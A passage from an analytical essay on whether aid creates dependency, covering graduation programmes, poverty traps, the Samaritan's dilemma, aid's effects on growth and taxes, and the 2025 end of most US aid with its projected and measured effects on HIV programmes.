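Results from other American trials are less clear. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a review by Corinth and Mayhew of the American Enterprise Institute, covers 30 randomised pilots and finds that employment rose by 0.8 percentage points on average. But only four gave money to at least 500 people, and most of the rest were probably too small to detect a change as small as the one Vivalt's team found.

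People who work less while receiving payments have not necessarily become less self-reliant. Someone who works four days a week because the payments let her may go back to five when they stop. She may find that harder if she has let a qualification lapse or lost touch with employers. Earnings a few years after the last payment would show which outcome is more common.

### How a graduation programme works

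Cash transfers leave recipients to turn the money into a livelihood themselves. BRAC, a large charity in Bangladesh, designed a programme that tries to give very poor families more help with this. Aid workers call it the graduation approach because it is meant to let them "graduate" from poverty and from help.

The charity Bandhan looked for the poorest families in West Bengal by having villagers sort their neighbours into five groups by wealth, then checking the poorest group against seven criteria, according to Banerjee, Duflo and Sharma's *Online Appendix*. One criterion was that the household had an able-bodied woman who could manage the asset, so we can learn little from the programme's results about people who are too old or ill to work.

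Each family then chooses a productive asset, such as a cow, a few goats or goods to trade. Staff train the family to look after it and pay a small stipend for the first months, because a hungry family might otherwise have to eat or sell its animals before they breed. Coaches visit regularly and encourage the family to save. All the help stops on a date set in advance.

KIOS's *Anti-poverty program is effective even in one of the world's toughest settings* (2026) describes a recent programme in the Somali city of Baidoa that followed this pattern. About 5,000 households received $42.50 a month for six months, along with coaching from the charity World Vision. They could then choose either a six-month training course or an asset worth about $370, and those who chose the asset overwhelmingly took goats. Fadumo Abdi Sheikh, who had lost everything to famine and drought some years earlier, received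 five goats and built up a herd of 15. She now earns up to $50 a month from butter. The programme ended in December 2024, and 68 per cent of the households now earn more. Some of them would have earned more without the programme, but the economist Dean Karlan, who did not work on the study, puts the results at the upper end of what such programmes achieve.

### After the help stopped

The main test of the approach is a randomised trial with 10,495 participants in Ethiopia, Ghana, Honduras, India, Pakistan and Peru. Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2015), in *A multifaceted program causes lasting progress for the very poor*, found that families in the programme had better psychological health and consumed more, mostly because they earned more from self-employment. Two years after the start, they worked about 85 hours (10 per cent) more a year than the comparison families. When the programme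 ended, they were doing significantly better in ten areas, including income, food security and health, and a year later they were still doing better in eight of the ten.

A separate trial in Bangladesh found a larger effect on work. After four years, women in the programme worked 170 fewer hours a year for pay and 388 more for themselves, 19 per cent more in total than before. A family with a cow would be expected to work more, because the cow needs feeding. The gift gave these women more to do, unlike the gifts Ellerman worries about, which remove the reason to act.

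It is less clear which parts of the programme are necessary, because most trials tested the whole package. A government programme in Uganda invited young adults to form groups and propose how they would use a grant to learn and start a trade. The groups it funded got about $382 per member, with no supervision. Four years later, their members were working 17 per cent more hours than those in unfunded groups and earning 38 per cent more. This suggests that some people can do well without a coach, though they had already formed a group and written a proposal. A very poor widow whom a charity has picked out may need more support. The Ugandan grants also come close to Ellerman's recommendation to fund something the doers already want to do.

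In a longer follow-up in West Bengal, *Long-Term Effects of the Targeting the Ultra Poor Program*, Banerjee, Duflo and Sharma (2021) tracked families for ten years after Bandhan gave them assets. The families' advantage over the comparison group grew for seven years and was still there after ten. Their consumption was 0.6 standard deviations higher, which would put the average family in the programme ahead of nearly three-quarters of the comparison families. Income was 0.3 standard deviations higher, and health and food security improved by less.

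Much of the lasting gain came from well-paid jobs, which families who had been in the programme were better at finding, often by migrating. Bandhan had given them livestock to look after at home, and some used the gains to move away. This is better evidence of self-reliance than a larger herd would be, because they succeeded at work that nobody had trained or equipped them to do.

### How a poverty trap would work

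One explanation for such lasting gains is that the gift lifted families out of a poverty trap. Suppose, for example, that a family's animals grow in value by half each year, and the family has to sell $400 worth every year to eat. With $800 of animals, it gains $400 and sells $400, so it stays where it is. With less, it has to sell more than it gains, so its herd shrinks, and with more it can keep some of the gain.

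The table follows four families that receive different kinds of help. The stipend pays for the family's food, so the family sells no animals while it lasts.

| Help | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $700 of animals | $700 | $650 | $575 | $463 | $294 | $41 |
| $900 of animals | $900 | $950 | $1,025 | $1,138 | $1,306 | $1,559 |
| $500 of animals, stipend for one year | $500 | $750 | $725 | $688 | $631 | $547 |
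| $500 of animals, stipend for two years | $500 | $750 | $1,125 | $1,288 | $1,531 | $1,897 |

The second and third families both get $900 in help. The one that gets it all at once escapes the trap, while the one that gets part of it as a stipend does not. In a trap, how donors give money can therefore matter more than how much they give. Two families that begin only $200 apart also end up in very different positions, even if they are equally skilled and work equally hard.

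The third family shows why long follow-ups matter. Its herd is shrinking and will be gone by the eighth year, but a researcher who visited a year after the stipend ended would call the programme a success, because the family would still have nearly one and a half times what it was given. The six-country trial's follow-up one year after the help ended could not rule out this kind of slow decline. The ten-year results from West Bengal make such a decline much less likely there.

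### Cows in Bangladesh

The other main explanation for poverty is that people differ in talent or motivation, in which case each family would drift back to its own level after a gift. The two explanations are hard to tell apart by watching poor families in ordinary times. If a threshold exists, families move away from it, so few will be close enough to show where it is. A large gift to many families at once makes the threshold easier to find, because it puts some of them just above it and others just below.

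*Why do people stay poor?* (Balboni, Bandiera and colleagues, 2021) followed 6,000 households in rural Bangladesh over 11 years, using a randomised programme that gave cows to very poor families. Families whose assets were above a certain level kept accumulating more and moved from casual labour on farms or in other people's homes to running small livestock businesses. Families below that level lost what they had gained. The researchers also estimated that almost all the families were in the wrong work to begin with, and that moving them into better work would be worth far more than the programme cost. They conclude that large transfers work where small ones may not. Parry's article about the study, also titled *Why do people stay poor?*, points out that policymakers still tend to prefer small loans and help with everyday spending.

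This is the best support so far for the "big push" that Ellerman rejected, though it concerns families, where his reply was weakest. The evidence has a gap, because the researchers could randomise who got a cow but not how much each family already owned. Families that started with a little more may also have been better at managing animals, which would help them escape poverty even if there were no poverty trap.

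The evidence against thresholds comes from trials of cash transfers. In the example, a $500 cash grant to buy animals would have achieved nothing lasting and a $1,000 grant would have transformed the families' lives, so doubling the grant would have much more than doubled its effect. Crosta and colleagues looked for this pattern across their trials and instead found that effects grew in proportion to the size of the grant, or slightly less than that. They also found that the benefits of lump sums faded modestly over time, whereas a family that had escaped a poverty trap should keep getting better off.

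These findings do not rule out poverty traps. Crosta's team compared the average results of whole studies, which could hide thresholds. If one family needs $300 to escape, its neighbour $500 and the next family $700, each increase in the grant frees a few more people and the average rises smoothly. The threshold may also be higher than any of the grants. Still, the simple version, in which everybody faces the same threshold and a programme just has to get them over it, fits the results of giving cows in Bangladesh better than the results of giving cash in general.

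### Ending on a date or at a threshold

Graduation programmes end on a set date, whether or not a family is ready, although their name suggests that people leave when they have passed a test. The average family did well afterwards, but that average can include families like the third one in the table, which needed one more year. Some of the Bangladeshi families received a cow but later slid back into poverty.

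A donor could instead help each family until its assets pass the threshold. In the example, the family that began with $500 of animals would leave in its second year, and one that began with $900 would need no stipend. No family would lose help too soon, and no money would go to families that could manage without it. Contingent help worked the same way in the block-building experiments, where the tutor did less once the child had succeeded.

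But a family can also decide not to pass. If a stipend of $400 a year stops when a family's herd is worth $800, a family with $750 of animals has a reason to sell one and stay below the line. Such a rule would bring back the tax on success that was almost absent from the seven government programmes, and its near absence may be part of the reason recipients kept working. A fixed end date gives nobody a reason to stay poor, and it lets families plan if the charity announces the date at the start and keeps to it.

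An exit test also requires knowing the threshold. Balboni's team found one for keeping cows in rural Bangladesh, and there is no reason to expect the same number to apply to goats in Baidoa. Passing the test also doesn't protect a family permanently, since a drought can kill a herd of any size.

Donors can avoid part of this dilemma by giving more at the start. A family given $900 of animals is above the threshold from the first day, so it has no stipend to lose by growing richer and does not depend on the charity choosing the right date to end support. The Kenyan lump sums worked roughly this way. But the family then has to make the money last, and the donor may spend $900 on somebody who needed $300.

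## Long-term aid to governments

A charity that gives a family a cow can leave after two years, but donors have supported some governments for more than half a century. A government that expects the support to continue has less reason to pay for its own clinics and schools. Economists disagree about how often aid leads governments to spend less of their own money on them. The best-known explanation of why it might is the Samaritan's dilemma, which James Buchanan modeled as a game in 1975.

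### The Samaritan's dilemma

In Buchanan's game, a helper either gives or refuses, and a recipient either works more or works less. Sescon's *The conditional altruist and the Samaritan's dilemma* reproduces the payoffs below from Buchanan's essay. They rank the four outcomes for each player from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

| | Recipient works more | Recipient works less |
|---|---|---|
| Helper gives | Helper 4, recipient 3 | Helper 3, recipient 4 |
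| Helper refuses | Helper 2, recipient 2 | Helper 1, recipient 1 |

The helper does better by giving, whether the recipient works more (a payoff of 4 instead of 2) or less (3 instead of 1). The recipient can see this, so he works less, which gives him a payoff of 4 instead of 3. The helper gets her second-best outcome and the recipient gets his best.

The result is the same whoever moves first. A helper could make the recipient work by announcing that she would never give, but her payoff would be 2 instead of 3. She wants her gift to depend on his effort.

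| What the helper announces | Recipient's best reply | Helper gets | Recipient gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I will always give" | Work less | 3 | 4 |
| "I will never give" | Work more | 2 | 2 |
| "I will give only if you work more" | Work more | 4 | 3 |

The conditional promise gives the helper the best outcome, but only if the recipient believes it. Suppose he ignores it and works less. Withholding help would now leave her with 1 and giving would leave her with 3, so she gives. He expects this, so the promise does not change his behaviour.

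A donor would most like a government to help pay for clinics, perhaps by raising a tax, but would rather pay for them alone than let them close. A finance minister who knows this can spend the government's money on something else.

Buchanan also described a passive version, in which the helper would prefer not to give if the recipient could manage without help. The recipient either works and gets nothing or works less and gets help, and both outcomes are stable. Whichever side commits first gets the outcome it prefers. A government can commit first by passing a budget with no money for vaccines just before donors decide on theirs.

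Refusing might still leave the helper better off if the game goes on for long enough. Suppose the rankings are amounts, and the helper refuses for one year while the recipient, who doesn't yet believe her, works less. She gets 1 that year. If he believes her from then on, she gets 4 every year, compared with 3 a year if she had always given. Her total after three years is 9 in both cases, so refusing leaves her better off only from the fourth year. An aid minister who expects to leave office after two years therefore has no reason to start refusing. Buchanan thought people had become too "soft" to accept such a short-term loss. According to ProMarket, an economics publication, he called for "strategic courage" and an ethic of responsibility under which people help only those who make an effort.

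ProMarket also points out that the dilemma arises only if the helper cares whether the recipient works. A helper who simply enjoys giving has no dilemma, although the recipient still works less. An aid agency whose superiors judge it by how much it spends is in much the same position.

### Why donors keep paying

Economists usually suggest that helpers limit their own discretion, either by publishing rules in advance or by giving the decision to an agent who must follow them. Donors have tried both, attaching conditions to loans and sending money through the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which can supposedly be stricter than a friendly government.

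The agents have often not been strict. The economist Paul Collier described how Kenya's government sold the same agricultural reform to the World Bank four times in 15 years, taking the money and then reversing the reform. In Zaire, Erwin Blumenthal, whom the IMF had sent to run part of the central bank, warned in 1982 that corruption under President Mobutu meant creditors would not get their money back. The IMF and Western governments kept lending. Mobutu's donors wanted to keep him as a Cold War ally as well as to relieve suffering, which made a threat to leave even less believable.

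*The institutional economics of foreign aid* (Svensson) argues that so many people share responsibility for aid that nobody is accountable for whether it works, and that several agencies operate in the same country without coordinating. If one donor refuses to pay for a neglected road and another pays, the government has lost nothing by neglecting it. *Aid, Incentives and Sustainability* (Gibson, Ostrom and colleagues, 2002), a study for the Swedish aid agency, reports that the agency suspected incentives created by aid were undermining the aid's lasting effects.

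### What matching funds change

Matching funds, which Ellerman recommends, make it easier for a donor to refuse aid. If a donor has agreed to add a dollar for each dollar the government spends on canals, and the government spends nothing, the donor owes nothing and doesn't have to decide to punish the government. The government can no longer work less and still receive aid, so it pays its share and gets a payoff of 3 instead of 1.

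A donor that matches a government's spending on canals still has to resist stepping in if the canals silt up. Matching also achieves little if the government would have spent the money anyway. A government that had planned to spend $10 million a year on canals can collect a $10 million match, cut its own canal budget to $5 million the following year and still have more canals than it planned. The donor has then partly paid for whatever the government did with the $5 million it saved.

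Another approach is to change what the recipient wants. *Transmuting Samaritan's Dilemmas in Irrigation Aid* (2010) argues that irrigation aid could favour joint investment strongly enough to turn the dilemma into a game in which both sides win. In the payoff table, the recipient's 3 and 4 would change places, so he would prefer working to resting when he gets help, and the helper could give without a threat.

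Sescon illustrates when this might happen with a farmer who works four hours a day on a small plot and cannot quite feed his family. Food aid that just covers the shortfall leaves him working four hours, while a larger amount may lead him to cut back to two. A tractor and some training could raise his working day to eight hours if he has spare land. If he doesn't, he may rent the tractor out and work less. On this view, the dilemma arises only when help substitutes for the recipient's effort rather than making that effort more worthwhile. In Philippine household data, Sescon found that people generally worked less when they received more gifts and remittances, though those who already worked long hours worked more.

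### Marjolin's memo

Most warnings about dependency come from outsiders, but Robert Marjolin gave one from the receiving side of the Marshall Plan, under which the United States gave Western Europe about $13 billion between 1948 and 1952. Marjolin ran the organization through which the European governments divided up the money. In a 1952 memo, which Ellerman quotes, he said that American aid had been necessary and would remain so for a time, but he thought it made it harder for governments to put their finances in order.

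Marjolin was worried about payments deficits. A country that imports more than it exports needs foreign currency to cover the difference, and its government can usually get it only through unpopular measures, such as cutting spending or devaluing its currency. If Washington always supplies the dollars, the government can put these measures off. He called the idea that American aid was always available "a factor destructive of willpower".

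The memo describes the same game Buchanan would describe 23 years later, but it is evidence only of what an experienced official feared. European industry was already producing more than before the war. Aid had come to less than 3 per cent of the recipients' combined national income, and governments had to set aside their own currency to match the value of American grants.

Ellerman says that Marshall Plan aid wound down because the Korean War made other demands on American money and because there was no permanent aid bureaucracy. (The United States kept giving Europe military aid.) If he is right, ending the aid did not require strategic courage. Ellerman infers that the moral hazard must be far worse in poor countries, where professional aid agencies never leave. The inference is plausible, but poor countries also have less to fall back on. A French minister who lost American aid could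 raise taxes through an existing administration.

### The case against aid

Peter Bauer, a development economist at the London School of Economics, argued from the 1950s onwards that aid was either unnecessary or useless. In his view, a country with the other conditions for growth can save or borrow the capital it needs, and a country without them will waste what it receives. He also thought that aid made politics more dangerous, because money that goes through a government gives people more reason to fight for control of that government. His argument is strongest for factories and ports, which can earn the money to repay a loan, and weaker for vaccinating children, which brings in no money to repay one.

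William Easterly, a former World Bank economist, criticized the model that donors used to calculate how much aid a country needed. It assumed that aid would turn into investment and investment into growth. Easterly calculated that if this had been true of Zambia, its income per head would have been about $20,000 by 1994, when it was actually about $600. The gap shows that the model was badly wrong, but it doesn't prove that aid did harm, because the price of copper, Zambia's main export, also collapsed. Easterly thinks aid fails because the people it is meant for cannot vote out an agency or stop buying from it, so planners never find out what went wrong.

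In *Dead Aid* (2009), the Zambian economist Dambisa Moyo argued that long-term aid to African governments had fed corruption and made them dependent. She did not object to emergency relief or private charity. She imagined telephoning African governments to say that aid would end permanently in exactly five years, after which they would have to rely on trade, foreign investment and borrowing. The five years' notice matters to her argument because it would give governments time to adapt. When the United States ended most of its aid in 2025, it gave far less notice.

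Angus Deaton's *The Great Escape* (2013) argues that aid undermines the self-reliance of citizens as well as governments. A government that depends on taxes has to persuade citizens to pay them, and those citizens can demand something in return. Aid lets a government manage without their consent and answer to donors instead, so citizens lose their means of making it act. Even good projects can have this effect, since a donor that builds an excellent hospital may free the government from having to explain why it did not build one.

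Deaton suggested that rich countries still help, but from outside, for instance by paying for research into diseases of the poor and removing trade rules that hurt poor countries. His argument depends on the testable claim that aid replaces taxes.

### The case for more aid

Jeffrey Sachs, who led the UN Millennium Project, replied that donors had never given enough for anyone to say that aid had failed. In *The End of Poverty* (2005) he calculated that sub-Saharan Africa received about $30 per person in aid in 2002. About $12 remained after subtracting foreign consultants, emergency aid, debt payments and debt relief. The United States was then giving about 0.2 per cent of its national income in aid, against a UN target of 0.7 per cent.

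Aid can be too small to achieve its aims and still large enough to corrupt a government, though critics find this hard to see. In a country where the average income is $300 a year, $30 of aid per person is 10 per cent of the economy. That may be too little to build roads, power lines and clinics all at once, but enough for a finance ministry to depend on. The weakness of Sachs's argument, as Ellerman complains, is that its defenders can explain away any failure by saying the aid was too small.

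Defenders of long-term aid have their best evidence in health. Donors helped pay for the campaign that eradicated smallpox, whose last natural case was in 1977. In sub-Saharan Africa, the share of children who die before age five has fallen by more than half since 1990, including in countries whose economies grew slowly. Aid paid for many of the vaccines and mosquito nets that contributed to this decline, though it was not the only cause.

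Eran Bendavid and Jayanta Bhattacharya (2009) tested the effect of a large American programme for HIV treatment that began in 2003. They compared 12 African countries where the programme concentrated its money with 29 where it did not, before and after it began. By 2007 the death rate from HIV in the focus countries was about 10 per cent lower than the comparison predicted, but the share of adults with HIV was no lower than predicted. The United States did not choose the countries at random, but it is hard to think of another reason why deaths would have begun to fall faster there just as the drugs arrived.

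These gains differ in how much support they need after donors leave. Smallpox has been eradicated and needs no further aid. People with HIV need drugs every day for life, so each life saved by treatment adds to a bill that a government or donor must keep paying. Deaton agreed that health programmes had saved many lives, but doubted that outsiders could build routine health services, which depend on a capable state.

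### Aid and growth

Donors may give aid to countries where growth is already failing, so economists have looked for an instrument, meaning something that changes how much aid a country gets but has no other connection with its growth.

Raghuram Rajan and Arvind Subramanian (2008), in *Aid and Growth*, predicted each country's aid from its historical ties to donors, such as having been a colony, and from its population relative to theirs. They found little robust evidence that aid had raised or lowered growth, even in countries with good policies or for particular kinds of aid. Galiani, Knack and colleagues (2016), in *The Effect of Aid on Growth*, object that this method fails because population and colonial history can affect growth in ways other than through aid, such as through the laws a former colony may have inherited.

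In *Counting Chickens When They Hatch* (2012), Michael Clemens and colleagues reanalysed the data from the best-known earlier studies, including Rajan and Subramanian's, without using an instrumental variable. They left out aid that could not raise growth within a few years, such as money for primary schools, and compared growth with aid in the previous period instead of the same one. With these changes, an increase in aid worth 1 per cent of national income was followed by a rise of at most 0.2 percentage points in annual growth. Using aid from the previous period makes it less likely that growth caused the aid, but donors may still give more to countries they expect to do well.

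Galiani's team found a better instrument in a World Bank rule. Since 1987, countries have normally qualified for the Bank's grants and soft loans only if their income per head is below a line, which rose with inflation from $580 to $1,175 by 2010. Crossing the line should not in itself change anything else about an economy. The team studied 35 countries that crossed it between 1987 and 2010. Aid fell by about 59 per cent as a share of national income, because other donors treated the line as a signal and cut their aid too.

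Each percentage point of national income that a country lost in aid lowered its annual growth per head by about 0.35 points, a large effect given that average growth in these countries was 2.9 per cent. The loss of aid probably slowed growth by reducing investment, which fell by an estimated half a point of national income for each point of aid lost. Capital in these countries was worth about two years' income, so this fall would slow capital growth by about a quarter of a point. That accounts for most of the effect if output grows in step with capital. But the estimate for investment was generally not statistically significant.

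Galiani's team acknowledge limits to the result. Countries that grow past the line probably use aid better than those that never reach it, and losing aid may do more harm than gaining it does good. Some countries may have crossed the line during a brief boom and would have slowed down anyway, though several checks gave no sign of this. The design also captures only the effects in the first few years after a country crosses the line.

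It is not clear what this means for self-reliance. We would expect growth to slow after aid falls if the aid had been useful, but also if the economy had come to depend on it. Telling these apart would require following the countries until they had adjusted. One encouraging sign is that, on average, they grew faster after crossing the line than before, although developing countries in general were doing better by then.

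The World Bank's income line also shows that donors can withdraw aid when they follow a published rule. When a country crossed the line, its other donors could have replaced the lost money, but they mostly reduced their own aid too. The line does penalise success, as an exit threshold in a graduation programme would, but a government that held back its whole economy to keep its soft loans would lose far more than it gained.

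Galiani's review describes another study, which used the political fragmentation of donor governments as an instrument and found no significant effect. It also cites a survey of studies published since 2008, which concluded that the large majority had found positive effects, especially over long periods. I don't expect a cross-country average to settle the dispute, since it mixes roads with army salaries and Botswana with Zaire. The evidence counts against the claim that aid has generally made countries poorer, but it is less informative about whether the gains survive without donors. *The Samaritan's Dilemma*, by Gibson, Andersson and colleagues, concludes that only a few aid programmes outlast donor support.

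### Aid and taxes

If Deaton is right, governments that receive more aid should collect less tax. *An Aid-Institutions Paradox?* (Todd Moss, Gunilla Pettersson and Nicolas van de Walle, 2006) reviewed the evidence and warned that large and lasting aid to African governments could weaken their incentive to collect taxes and build institutions. One of the main studies at the time, from the IMF, covered 107 countries between 1970 and 2000. It found that loans were associated with higher tax revenue and grants with lower revenue. In the most corrupt countries, the lost revenue cancelled out the whole grant. The difference between loans and grants makes sense because a government has to repay a loan out of future taxes.

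Later work has weakened the finding. Paul Clist and Oliver Morrissey (2011) used data on 82 developing countries and found signs that aid was associated with higher tax revenue since the 1980s. Part of the problem was the data, because some sources counted oil royalties as taxes and others did not, and many of the poorest countries had gaps of several years. Morrissey, Wilson Prichard and Sebastian Torrance (2014) used a new dataset that corrected many of these faults and found no robust evidence that aid reduced taxes. IMF researchers who revisited the question still found a negative link between grants and tax revenue, but a weaker one than before.

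Even a reliable negative link between aid and tax revenue could have several explanations. A civil war stops a government from collecting taxes and also attracts aid. In the 1980s and 1990s, donors pressed many African governments to cut tariffs, which were among the easiest taxes to collect, so revenue could have fallen because governments did what donors wanted. In Ellerman's terms, that would be overriding, while undercutting would be a government no longer bothering to collect taxes because it had aid. Donors have also paid for new tax offices and pushed for value-added tax, which may explain why aid was later associated with higher revenue.

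Deaton could reply that his argument is about consent, which the amount of tax does not measure. A government can raise more money by taxing imports, which few voters notice, and still not need to bargain with its citizens. This is a reasonable reply, but the most direct test of his argument has yet to support it, and the remaining evidence is mostly historical.

### Dependency in emergencies

Aid workers also worry about dependency when they hand out food. In the 2000s officials in several African countries cut rations because they feared that people would stop farming. Paul Harvey and Jeremy Lind reviewed the evidence in *Dependency and Humanitarian Relief* (2005) and found little to support this fear. Relief usually came late, stopped without warning and met only a small part of a household's needs, so people who relied on it would have gone hungry. Recipients kept farming, trading, borrowing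 and migrating.

Sescon's farmer would do the same, since he works less only when the food more than covers his shortfall. In a separate study of Ethiopian households, the economists Christopher Barrett, Awudu Abdulai and John Hoddinott (2005) found that those receiving food aid worked less on their farms, but the difference largely disappeared once the researchers accounted for land, age and other characteristics. Dependency can seem common because people who already farm less, such as elderly people with little land, also qualify for more food.

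Harvey and Lind thought the word "dependency" did harm because it let officials present ration cuts as a kindness. They also argued that it is good for people to be able to depend on help in a famine, and that the real failure was that they could not. Their review does not show that generous, reliable relief would be harmless, since hardly anyone had received such relief. It also concerns families, and a government, unlike a family, can run down its grain reserve expecting foreigners to refill it.

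### Countries that outgrew aid

South Korea is the usual example of a country that stopped depending on aid. In the decade after the Korean War, American aid paid for most of its imports. By one count, it received nearly as much American economic aid between 1946 and 1978 as all of Africa. It joined the rich countries' committee of aid donors in 2010. The United States gave Taiwan about $100 million a year until 1965, when it ended economic aid after a year's notice. When Botswana became independent in 1966, it was one of the poorest countries in the world, and British grants covered about half of its government's budget. It stopped needing them within about seven years.

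These cases are hard to reconcile with the view that heavy aid always creates dependency, or with Ellerman's claim that aid agencies had little to do with East Asia's success.

But the histories of South Korea, Taiwan and Botswana partly support Buchanan. In the 1950s South Korea's president, Syngman Rhee, kept the currency overvalued, partly so that American forces would have to pay more dollars for local money. This held back exports, which would have earned the country dollars of its own. Growth took off in the 1960s, when a new government, knowing that American grants were shrinking, turned to exports. Taiwan also reformed its trade policy around 1960, under pressure from American officials who wanted aid to end and offered extra money for reform. Botswana's government told donors to fit their projects into its own development plan and turned down some projects that did not fit.

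We can't be sure from these countries that heavy aid works if it comes with a credible end date, because they differed from others in too many ways. South Korea and Taiwan had carried out land reform and taught most of their people to read, both faced a hostile neighbour that gave their governments a strong reason to build up the economy, and both could sell freely to the United States. Botswana found diamonds a year after independence. We also can't tell whether the approaching end of aid caused growth or the prospect of growth led donors to end aid, since American officials chose to stop when they thought Taiwan could manage.

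People also remember these three because they succeeded. A list of the governments that received the most aid in the 1960s would include South Vietnam, which collapsed in 1975 soon after Congress cut its aid.

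## The sudden end of US aid in 2025 and planned exits before it

Taiwan had a year to prepare for the end of American economic aid, but in 2025 the United States gave most recipients no notice. On 20 January, the day he returned to office, Donald Trump signed an order suspending existing foreign aid programmes, except emergency food and military aid. Theopista Masenge, a paediatrician, was at a hospital in Mbeya, Tanzania, introducing new treatments for children with high levels of HIV, when she got a call telling her to stop work, as Kent reports in *The Trump administration said it would prioritize ending mother-to-child HIV transmission* (2026).

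Much of the money had gone through the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which managed more than $35 billion in 2024. On 10 March the government announced that it would cancel 83 per cent of the agency's programmes. By September it had dismantled the agency and cut annual spending on global health by nearly 70 per cent, according to Think Global Health's *The New America First Global Health Strategy*.

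Recipients could not easily turn to other donors. Britain, France, the Netherlands and Belgium also announced cuts of between 25 and 40 per cent to their aid budgets, according to *Evaluating the impact of two decades of USAID interventions* (2025) by Cavalcanti, de Sales and colleagues. UNAIDS, the UN's AIDS agency, reported in its statement *Global HIV response falters as reemergence looms* (2026) that aid from all donors together fell by 23 per cent in 2025, the sharpest drop on record.

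The effects on HIV are the easiest to trace, because the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR), whose early results Bendavid and Bhattacharya studied, keeps detailed records. Mandavilli reports in *New PEPFAR data show worrying declines in testing and treatment for HIV* that officials at first told groups abroad to stop handing out HIV drugs bought with American money, even drugs already in clinics. Days later the government let life-saving work resume but kept most prevention programmes curtailed, according to The Financial Express' *World risks HIV resurgence as funding falls 18%*.

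### The State Department's case

Officials justified the change partly in terms of self-reliance. In September, Secretary of State Marco Rubio introduced the State Department's *America First Global Health Strategy* (2025). He credited American health aid with saving more than 26 million lives but complained of "a culture of dependency" among recipients. The department calculated that less than 40 per cent of the money paid for drugs, tests and frontline health workers. The rest went on training, management and other overheads, much of it through organizations that had a financial incentive not to hand over the work. In the 23 largest programmes, recipient governments paid only 30 to 40 per cent of the costs. That share had hardly changed in five years, although each of the last three administrations had planned to transfer the programmes to local control.

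PEPFAR had built its own supply chains, staff and data systems alongside those of health ministries, much like the aid agencies Ellerman criticises for doing the job themselves. The department thinks this is one reason health improved so quickly, and also why governments could not afford to keep the programmes going.

The department cites four provinces of Zambia as evidence that governments can take over. American money there began going to provincial governments instead of US-based contractors. Treatment coverage and viral suppression rose by 31 per cent, and the cost per patient fell by 44 per cent. A similar change in several Kenyan counties cut the cost of technical assistance by 70 per cent. The department did not compare these places with others that kept their contractors. Local governments in both countries also took over management while the United States was still paying, so the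 results are weak evidence of how they would cope without its money.

Under the new strategy, the United States promised to keep paying in full for the frontline workers and supplies it already supported until the end of its 2026 fiscal year. After that, governments would pay a share that depended on their income, and the United States could withhold money from those that missed their targets. This is the co-payment Ellerman recommends, combined with a threat to withhold aid. The Samaritan's dilemma makes such threats hard to believe, but fewer governments are likely to doubt this one after the sudden end of US aid in 2025.

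The department expects most of the 71 countries it supports to reach "full self-reliance" during their five-year agreements, according to Brookings' *The new America First Global Health Strategy could erode years of progress*. By April 2026, 28 countries had signed agreements that covered HIV. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, estimates that the countries signing such agreements will receive an average of 58 per cent less a year than in 2024. Moyo had also proposed five years, but she wanted donors to give notice before cutting aid.

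### How researchers projected 14 million deaths

In July 2025 Cavalcanti and colleagues forecast in the medical journal The Lancet that the cuts would cause about 14 million extra deaths by 2030. They first estimated how many deaths USAID had prevented. For each year from 2001 to 2021, they sorted 133 low- and middle-income countries into four bands by how much USAID money they received per person. They then estimated how a country's death rate changed when it moved between bands, adjusting for income, health spending, clean water and other influences on survival.

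| USAID money per person per year | Deaths at all ages | Deaths under age five |
|---|---|---|
| Less than $1.97 | Baseline | Baseline |
| $1.97 to $3.96 | 6% lower | 14% lower |
| $3.97 to $7.09 | 9% lower | 20% lower |
| $7.10 or more | 15% lower | 32% lower |

The researchers simulated every country up to 2030 twice, once with USAID spending held at its 2023 level and once with spending 83 per cent lower in 2025 and zero from 2026. The forecast is the difference in deaths between the two simulations, with a plausible range of 8.5 to 19.7 million.

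Suppose 170,000 people die each year in a country in the top band. If aid has lowered the death rate by 15 per cent, 200,000 a year would die without it, so the forecast adds 30,000 deaths for every year after aid ends.

This calculation assumes that nobody replaces the money. It also assumes that losing aid does as much harm as receiving it did good, and almost at once, since the model already adds 1.8 million deaths in 2025. The harm could be smaller or slower, because some of what aid pays for, such as a well or a nurse's training, lasts for years after the payments end. But it could be greater than the original benefit if a sudden stop breaks up clinics and supply chains that took years to build.

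The estimate of past benefits may also be too high. Cavalcanti's team credits USAID with preventing 25.5 million deaths from HIV, about as many as the US government claims for the whole of PEPFAR, although USAID handled only 60 per cent of PEPFAR's bilateral money in 2023. Countries that received a lot from USAID probably received a lot from other donors too, so the estimate may include deaths those donors prevented. In the study's favour, the researchers found no significant link between USAID money and deaths from injuries, which aid should hardly affect. They describe their results as strong but not definitive evidence of a causal effect.

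*Wealth redistribution policies to mitigate the impact of development assistance defunding* cites another forecast, in which aid from all donors to 93 countries shrinks by 11 per cent a year, causing 9.4 million deaths by 2030.

The Lancet forecast did not break down the future deaths by cause. But if HIV's share of them was the same as its share of the deaths USAID is supposed to have prevented, there would have been nearly half a million extra AIDS deaths in 2025.

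### What had happened by late 2026

The measured changes in HIV programmes were much more mixed. The table combines worldwide estimates by UNAIDS (2026) with PEPFAR's own figures, as reported in Mandavilli and KIOS's *Two startlingly different views on long-awaited data on America's anti-HIV efforts* (2026).

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| International money for HIV programmes | $8.8 billion | $7.3 billion |
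| PEPFAR-supported HIV tests, last quarter | 21.9 million | 17.2 million |
| PEPFAR-supported HIV diagnoses, last quarter | 385,000 | 307,000 |
| Pregnant and breastfeeding women starting preventive drugs through PEPFAR, last quarter | 43,000 | 103,000 |
| New HIV infections worldwide | 1.3 million | 1.2 million |
| AIDS-related deaths worldwide | 600,000 | 570,000 |

AIDS deaths therefore appear to have fallen slightly in the year when the forecast implied a large rise. The main reason is that the United States kept paying for treatment. At the end of 2025, 32.1 million people worldwide were receiving HIV drugs, 3 per cent more than a year earlier, compared with a usual rise of about 4 per cent. Other donors and local governments filled many of the most critical gaps, and some health workers kept working without pay.

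UNAIDS estimates deaths rather than counting them directly, and its range for 2025 is 430,000 to 780,000. Frontline AIDS's *UNAIDS report raises urgent questions* calls the low figures "surprising" after such disruption and warns that more people may be going undiagnosed. Untreated HIV usually takes years to kill, so few people who caught it because prevention stopped in 2025 would have died that year.

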